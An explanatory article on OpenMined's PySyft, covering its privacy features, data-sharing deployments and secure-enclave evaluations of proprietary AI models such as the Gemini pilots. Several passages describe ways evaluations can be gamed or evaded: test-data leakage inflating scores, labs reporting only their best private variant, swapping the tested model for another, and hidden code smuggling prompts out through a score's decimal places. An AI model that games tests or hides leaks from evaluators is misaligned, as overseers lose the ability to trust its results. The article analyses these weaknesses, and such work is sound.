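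The usual version of the diabetes dataset has 500 people without diabetes and 268 with it, so a program that always predicts "no diabetes" is right 65.1 percent of the time. The models at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1 did worse than that, and the one at ε = 4 did only 2 points better. Ryffel and colleagues reported neither this baseline nor how they split the data, so the baseline for their test cases could differ by a few points. With only 768 rows, noise that hides one person also hides much of the pattern. The noise would probably have reduced accuracy less on a larger dataset.

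By 2020 the feature seems to have disappeared. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues reviewed PySyft as it stood at the end of May that year and noted that OpenMined's website advertised many differential privacy mechanisms, but "they are nowhere to be found". They praised the tutorial notebooks but found no built-in datasets or methods for combining models, and concluded that PySyft was a low-level tool for advanced users.

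Some of the reviewers worked at Sherpa.ai, and their paper presents that company's rival framework as the remedy. They also made at least one mistake, describing PySyft's multi-party computation as based on homomorphic encryption when it mainly used secret sharing. Still, anyone can easily check whether public code contains a feature, and OpenMined was warning people at the time not to use the library to protect data. Perhaps the 2018 code never became a maintained part of PySyft.

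Differential privacy then became central to the design. A guide by the United Nations (2023) describes a system that matches OpenMined's plans for 0.6 and 0.7, without naming a version. A data scientist worked on the private data through a pointer, using functions from NumPy, a standard Python library for arrays. To see a result, the data scientist had to accept added noise and spend privacy budget. PySyft kept a separate budget for each person in the data, which allows more queries for the same protection. Ordinary accounting assumes the worst case for everyone, so a query can use up the budget of people it barely affects.

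Calculating the privacy loss of queries in software came closest to controlling outputs without a human reviewer. In a UN trade pilot, queries needed no manual approval. But the software can only calculate privacy loss for operations it supports, and the United Nations noted that PySyft was limited to specific types of queries and arithmetic combinations of them. From version 0.8, data scientists could submit almost any Python code. The reviewer became necessary again because PySyft can't calculate the privacy loss of an arbitrary program.

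Budgets were still used in the 0.8 period, but accounts differ on what enforced them. OpenMined's *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, published by the UK government, describes PySyft as automatically enforcing a budget set by the data owner. OpenDP, a project that develops a separate differential privacy library, reports that LinkedIn required researchers to write their queries with that library and gave each of them a budget. The accounts could both be right if PySyft only tracked how much of the budget had been used and OpenDP's library added the noise. Budgets were not standard in every deployment. In June 2024, Mitchell still listed combining PySyft with differential privacy as a future idea for the Census Bureau.

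OpenMined mentions neither differential privacy nor a privacy budget in its introduction to the 0.10 package. The census example returns an exact number, and nothing in it limits how many jobs a data scientist may submit. A data scientist can add noise inside the script, but the owner then has to check that the noise is sufficient and track the total privacy loss.

### Deployments and the data behind them

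The best evidence that the approach works comes from the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after the 2019 attacks on two mosques in New Zealand. Its members wanted outsiders to study whether recommendation algorithms promote harmful content. By the end of the first phase in November 2023, four external researchers had sent queries to LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion, and both companies had loaded real data.

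Dailymotion's dataset linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to test whether sexually suggestive videos got extra promotion, and submitted their code with an explanation. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive content.

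LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in a user's feed in one session. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10 percent of videos received 75 percent of recommendations. A professional network and a video site are different products, so this comparison doesn't show that one algorithm is fairer.

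These were completed analyses of private data, which no other PySyft deployment described here has been shown to produce. They were not fully independent, because the UN guide lists Jack Bandy, one of the four people who wrote the technical report, as a member of OpenMined. The platforms also decided what to load. Beers and Toner point out that owners could refuse any research question, and that future versions might need safeguards against companies deleting records before an audit. Work with two willing companies is not enough to support OpenMined's broad conclusion that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight.

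Twitter's project stopped at an earlier stage, as far as published accounts show. In January 2022 the company announced that it would use PySyft to let outsiders replicate its study of political content, which had found that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries. The first test used synthetic data, with about a billion rows in the largest dataset. In *investing in privacy enhancing tech to advance transparency in ML*, the company said it hoped to share the actual data later. In an account contributed by Twitter and OpenMined staff, the United Nations reports that the test showed PySyft could track millions of individual budgets, but reports no replication on real data.

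National statistics offices have also tested the software, but on trade figures that the UN already publishes. In the UN trade pilot, offices from the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy each ran a PySyft node and asked for the total value of goods traded across all of them. The exports one country records should match the imports another records, but often they don't, so a private comparison could help find errors. The UN lists the pilot as an ongoing proof of concept.

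The next project aimed to match individual records across borders. Statistics Canada matched records with Italy's statistics office in February 2024 and with the US Census Bureau in May. The software compared names, birth dates and addresses and returned only the number of matches, which was 813 in the second test. Mitchell says these tests used open data. *A New Model for International Privacy Preserving Data Sharing* (2024), a paper on the Census Bureau's website, describes the records as synthetic. A public set of invented records would fit both descriptions.

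The 813 matches therefore show that servers in two countries could work together, but not that the agencies' lawyers would allow the same on real records. The test took some effort to set up. Canada's office, for instance, had to obtain a cloud subscription through a government IT agency. OpenMined planned a second phase for 2025, using synthetic data modelled on private data, and a final phase using the private data itself. No result from either phase seems to be public. Mitchell, whose agency stood to benefit, wrote that such tools were often "still in pre-production development".

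Other projects are known mainly from announcements. OpenMined joined as a launch partner in the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power and data. In September 2025 OpenMined presented a NAIRR project on student retention, and in March 2026 it marked two years in the programme. These announcements do not show that an analysis was completed. OpenMined also calls PySyft the "infrastructure of choice" for Reddit's researcher programme, which Beers and Toner describe as a beta.

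### Federated learning and the FL-Net assessment

A job runs once and returns a result, while federated learning needs many rounds of exchange. OpenMined now handles federated learning in a separate package, syft-flwr, named after Syft and Flower, an open-source framework that converts ordinary training code into federated code. OpenMined advertises training across private datasets using only Google's hosted notebooks. Reading the training code doesn't stop the model updates from leaking information.

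In September 2026 Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, assessed PySyft and 13 other frameworks against five requirements for medical research:

| Requirement | PySyft | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Convert each hospital's data to a common format | Not met | Owners describe their data, but PySyft does not convert it |
| Secure, controlled and logged access | Met | Owners control access and approve computations |
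| Reusable, versioned workflows | Partly met | Code requests are reusable but have no versioning |
| Find suitable patients before training | Partly met | Researchers can explore mock data, but only manually |
| Trace each result to its code and approvals | Partly met | Downloaded results lose their link to the code request |

No existing framework met all five requirements. FL-Net, which Süwer and colleagues built, did, but they also chose the requirements. They had tested it only on public datasets, simulating up to 50 hospitals on one server, and still planned to roll it out to ten real hospitals.

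The first mark seems fair and matters in practice. If one hospital records weight in kilograms and another in pounds, a script that runs at both will produce meaningless results unless someone first converts the weights to the same unit. PySyft leaves that work to its users.

The full mark that Süwer and colleagues gave PySyft for security looks too generous. Their criteria require code to run in isolation from the rest of the system, but servers up to version 0.9.5 could run approved code inside the server process, so those versions should have failed.

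Süwer and colleagues' mark for tracing results may be too harsh for the current version. In 0.10, the data scientist opens an output through the named job that produced it, so the two stay linked at least until someone copies the file elsewhere. Süwer and colleagues based their assessment on a 2021 book chapter and OpenMined's documentation, and they describe code requests, the term used before 0.10. They assessed Flower separately, but not its combination with PySyft, which a hospital would now use to train a model with OpenMined's tools.

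## Testing private AI models inside secure enclaves

In an ordinary PySyft job, only the data owner has information to keep private. Both sides do when an outside evaluator wants to test a company's private AI model with questions the company must not see.

The evaluator needs to keep the test prompts secret, because training a model on them, even by accident, raises its score without making it any better. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data for roughly half of 31 models. The company wants to protect the model's weights, since they are expensive to produce and anyone with a copy can run the model.

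So either the evaluator risks exposing its prompts or the company risks exposing its model's weights. An evaluator who tests the model through the company's online interface sends the company every prompt in readable form. Keeping the prompts private requires a copy of the weights, and Trask and colleagues know of no outsider who has received a frontier model's weights for that purpose. In practice, evaluators rely on contracts and on the company's promise not to log the prompts, which they can't easily verify.

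This is a real problem for evaluations of proprietary models, but not for models with public weights, which anyone can download and test in private. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* is therefore too broad in describing it as a problem in every AI evaluation until now. For proprietary models, OpenMined puts the model and the prompts in a secure enclave that neither side can look inside.

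### What the hardware guarantees

The chip creates a new key to encrypt an enclave's memory each time the enclave starts. The key stays inside the hardware and disappears when the enclave stops.

Attestation guards against an operator who runs a different program from the one the user asked for and sends back false results. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. As the enclave starts, each layer of software takes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs a report that lists the hashes. Before sending any data, the user checks four things:

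- The signature comes from a genuine chip, which the manufacturer's certificates confirm.
- The report contains a random number that the user has just supplied. Without this, the operator could reuse an old report.
- The report contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The user encrypts the data for that key, so the operator can't show a report from one machine and receive the data on another.
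- The hashes match those of the software that the user expects.

The last check is useful only if the user knows which software produces those hashes. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hashes. Nobody outside the manufacturer can do this for the chip's lowest-level software, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for that part.

A perfect match identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the enclave allows remote logins, an administrator could log in after the attestation and change the code. A program could also copy the user's data to another computer. The enclave therefore needs an operating system with no remote login, keyboard or screen, and its programs must not be able to send messages out freely.

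### What PySyft adds

Two users can also share an enclave if both check its attestation and agree on the program before sending their data. This gives them roughly what secure multi-party computation offers, but they rely on the hardware instead of secret shares.

PySyft handles the agreement between them. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure for an AI evaluation as follows:

1. The company prepares the model's weights and inference code (the program that runs the model). The evaluator prepares prompts and evaluation code.
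2. One of them rents and launches an enclave with PySyft installed. That party can switch the enclave off, but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party uses the PySyft client to request the attestation, and checks it.
4. If necessary, each uploads a mock version of the model or the prompts, so that the other can write code that fits. They can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
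5. Each uploads the real files and code through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on. The enclave then shuts down.

The sixth step causes a new problem, since the inference code can reveal how the model works. A company that hides its weights will probably want to hide some of this code too, but the evaluator can't approve code without knowing what it does with the prompts.

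OpenMined's companion library syft-restrict is meant to let a company hide parts of its model code while assuring the evaluator that the hidden parts cannot send the prompts away. It checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an allow-list. This can work because even a secret model consists of ordinary public operations, such as adding and multiplying tensors, and none of them opens a network connection. The company can still hide how it combines them. The evaluator can hide parts of the evaluation code in the same way.

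However, an allow-list does not control what ends up in the result. Hidden code could use only arithmetic to encode a prompt in the decimal places of a score, and the company could recover the prompt if it receives that score. An evaluator worried about this would have to withhold the detailed results from the company, which the seventh step allows.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried the approach across two organisations in 2024, with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used public substitutes, so neither side risked exposing private material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's secret test.

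The setup was fairly demanding. Each organisation ran its own Datasite on a Kubernetes cluster with at least two machines. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) with enclave support. Each party also had to change its firewall rules so that the three systems could connect.

With everyone on one call, writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner write that the run took "under two hours", which is true but makes it sound much slower than it was.

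Trask and colleagues concluded that human agreement takes more time than computation. Their test used five rows and a tiny model, so computation would be expected to take less time, and the ratio between the two is weak evidence about larger evaluations. Still, *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who led work on OpenMined's PyGrid platform, supports their conclusion more generally. The designer interviewed AI companies, researchers and non-profits between 2021 and 2023 and found that they struggled to interpret the security guarantees and agree on rules, even when the technology worked.

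The 2024 team reported several limitations. The evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, which no company would accept for a secret model. The participants found the security details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. Large models need several GPUs, and the timing of messages between those GPUs could leak information about the model.

The team said the last problem still needed research. A few months later, Beers and Toner wrote that "the foundational research challenges have already been addressed" and that only engineering remained, which seems too optimistic. Their employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early funder of PySyft.

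### The Gemini pilots

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which outside evaluators examined a Gemini Flash-Lite model without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

Two pilots tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, using its own prompts to try to get the model to produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

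For the AILuminate test, the enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The software included PySyft 0.10 and Google's own programs for running Gemini. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its staff then scored. The attestation therefore covers how the model produced its answers, but not how AVERI scored them.

The pilots' main achievement is that the organisations agreed to take part. Unlike in 2024, this required Google's security and legal staff to let a proprietary model into the enclave, and MLCommons to risk prompts that would lose much of their value if they leaked.

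Readers learn almost nothing about Gemini from the pilots, however. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but *Double Blind Evals* contains no scores. It also omits the number of prompts, the running time and the cost, so other evaluators can't use it to estimate what a similar test would require.

Trask and colleagues take their figure for the enclave's overhead, "less than 5%", from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which makes the chip, rather than from the pilot. They report no measurement of their own. The 2024 team had also cited an outside source for the same figure. It may well be right for the GPU's own calculations, but it isn't evidence of the overhead for a complete evaluation with PySyft.

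Calling a model that fits on one GPU "frontier-class" is also generous. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 1,000 GB and would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections, which they list as future work.

The Gemini pilots can be called the first only because they combined a secret general-purpose model with another organisation's secret benchmark. Earlier in 2026, MLCommons' MedPerf project had evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google enclave product the pilots also used.

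### How much the evaluator still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave keeps its contents secret unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. In the pilots, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and was the party the prompts had to be hidden from.

This would matter less if Google had only supplied the computer, because enclaves are built to keep out whoever runs the machine. But AVERI also depended on Google in three other ways, all of which Trask and colleagues acknowledge:

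- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.
- AVERI could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hashes, because each build requires private signing keys. Google publishes the expected values and the source code, and an outside party has validated the build process.
- Some of Google's code for running Gemini stayed proprietary. Replacing it with open-source parts was too much work for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the allow-list could not cover all of it.

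The third point is the most serious because syft-restrict is meant to let an evaluator accept hidden code without trusting the company that wrote it. In the first important test, some hidden code ran without syft-restrict's check. Trask and colleagues told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Isaac and colleagues' statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore too strong. The setup probably prevents accidental leaks, such as prompts ending up in a log that someone later uses for training. That is valuable, since accidents may be more common than deliberate leaks. But it protects less well against a company that deliberately hides a leak in its own code. There is no sign that Google did this, and it would have gained little by doing so in a demonstration.

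Google took a smaller risk than the evaluators because its weights never left its own cloud, while the evaluators sent their prompts to a machine that Google ran. Using a third company's cloud, as in the 2024 trial, would require more equal trust from both sides, but Google would have to let its weights leave its own infrastructure.

An enclave can also fail without collusion. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several attacks on this kind of hardware, including side-channel attacks, in which the attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing. A flaw that allows this could expose the prompts without the chip maker's help. Attestation helps somewhat, because once a flaw is known, users can refuse enclaves with outdated software.

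People from the participating organisations wrote all the accounts of the pilots discussed here. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons or the Singapore institute. Half work at Google, including Andrew Trask, who lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. OpenMined also names Google among PySyft's early funders. The paper describes its technical limits fairly openly, but an outside security team could better judge how much they matter.

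### What secret prompts do not fix

The term "double-blind" may mislead readers. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the drug, so their expectations can't influence the result. Here, AVERI's staff knew they were scoring a Google model. "Mutual secrecy", which Trask and colleagues also use, is a more accurate name.

Secret prompts can also be flawed, and outsiders can't check a private benchmark for badly worded questions or wrong answer keys as they could a public one. They have to trust the people who wrote and scored it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, from ICLR Blogposts, raises a related concern about companies that sell training data and also run private benchmarks. If the same experts shape both, their personal preferences will favour models trained on the company's data.

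A company that tests its model in an enclave could still report only its best score, unless the evaluator limits the number of attempts or publishes every result. Trask and colleagues open their paper with a laboratory that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score.

The company could also submit one model for testing and offer its customers another. Beers and Toner suggested that future versions of OpenMined's system could guard against this, but *Double Blind Evals* describes no way for a customer to check which model passed the test.

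### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge designed their system for that customer. The company and the auditor send the encrypted model and test to an enclave, which produces a single score. The hardware signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. Customers later use the model inside another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed link to the audit score.

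They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model that they compressed to four bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversations. They then compared it with the same model outside an enclave:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
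|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores at the enclave's hourly price | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10 percent slower. It doubled the cost mainly because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine with eight cores to get four for the enclave. The lack of a GPU raised the cost far more. They report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. By their prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU.

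Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU enclave could reduce the overhead to about five times, while Trask and colleagues cite less than 5 percent. The two figures may not count the same things, but the gap is large, and neither team measured the overhead of a GPU enclave. The Gemini pilots would have been a good opportunity to do so.

The Cambridge team criticised OpenMined's 2023 work on enclaves for lacking generality and reproducibility. OpenMined has since tested a much more capable model, but reproducibility is still a weakness because evaluators can't rebuild the whole software stack. The Cambridge team's own prototype requires users to trust Amazon, which supplies both the hardware and the cloud, and it wasn't tested with a secret model or benchmark.

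### The agreement with CAISI

The US government is also interested in OpenMined's approach. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined on 27 March, five months before Google published its pilot.

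Under the agreement, CAISI and OpenMined plan to use PySyft and its successors for evaluations where the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. NIST wants the research to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring AI systems, including their effects on workers' productivity. The announcement includes no results, and no model, company or date for a first test. CAISI did not take part in the Gemini pilots, so they are not a result of this agreement.
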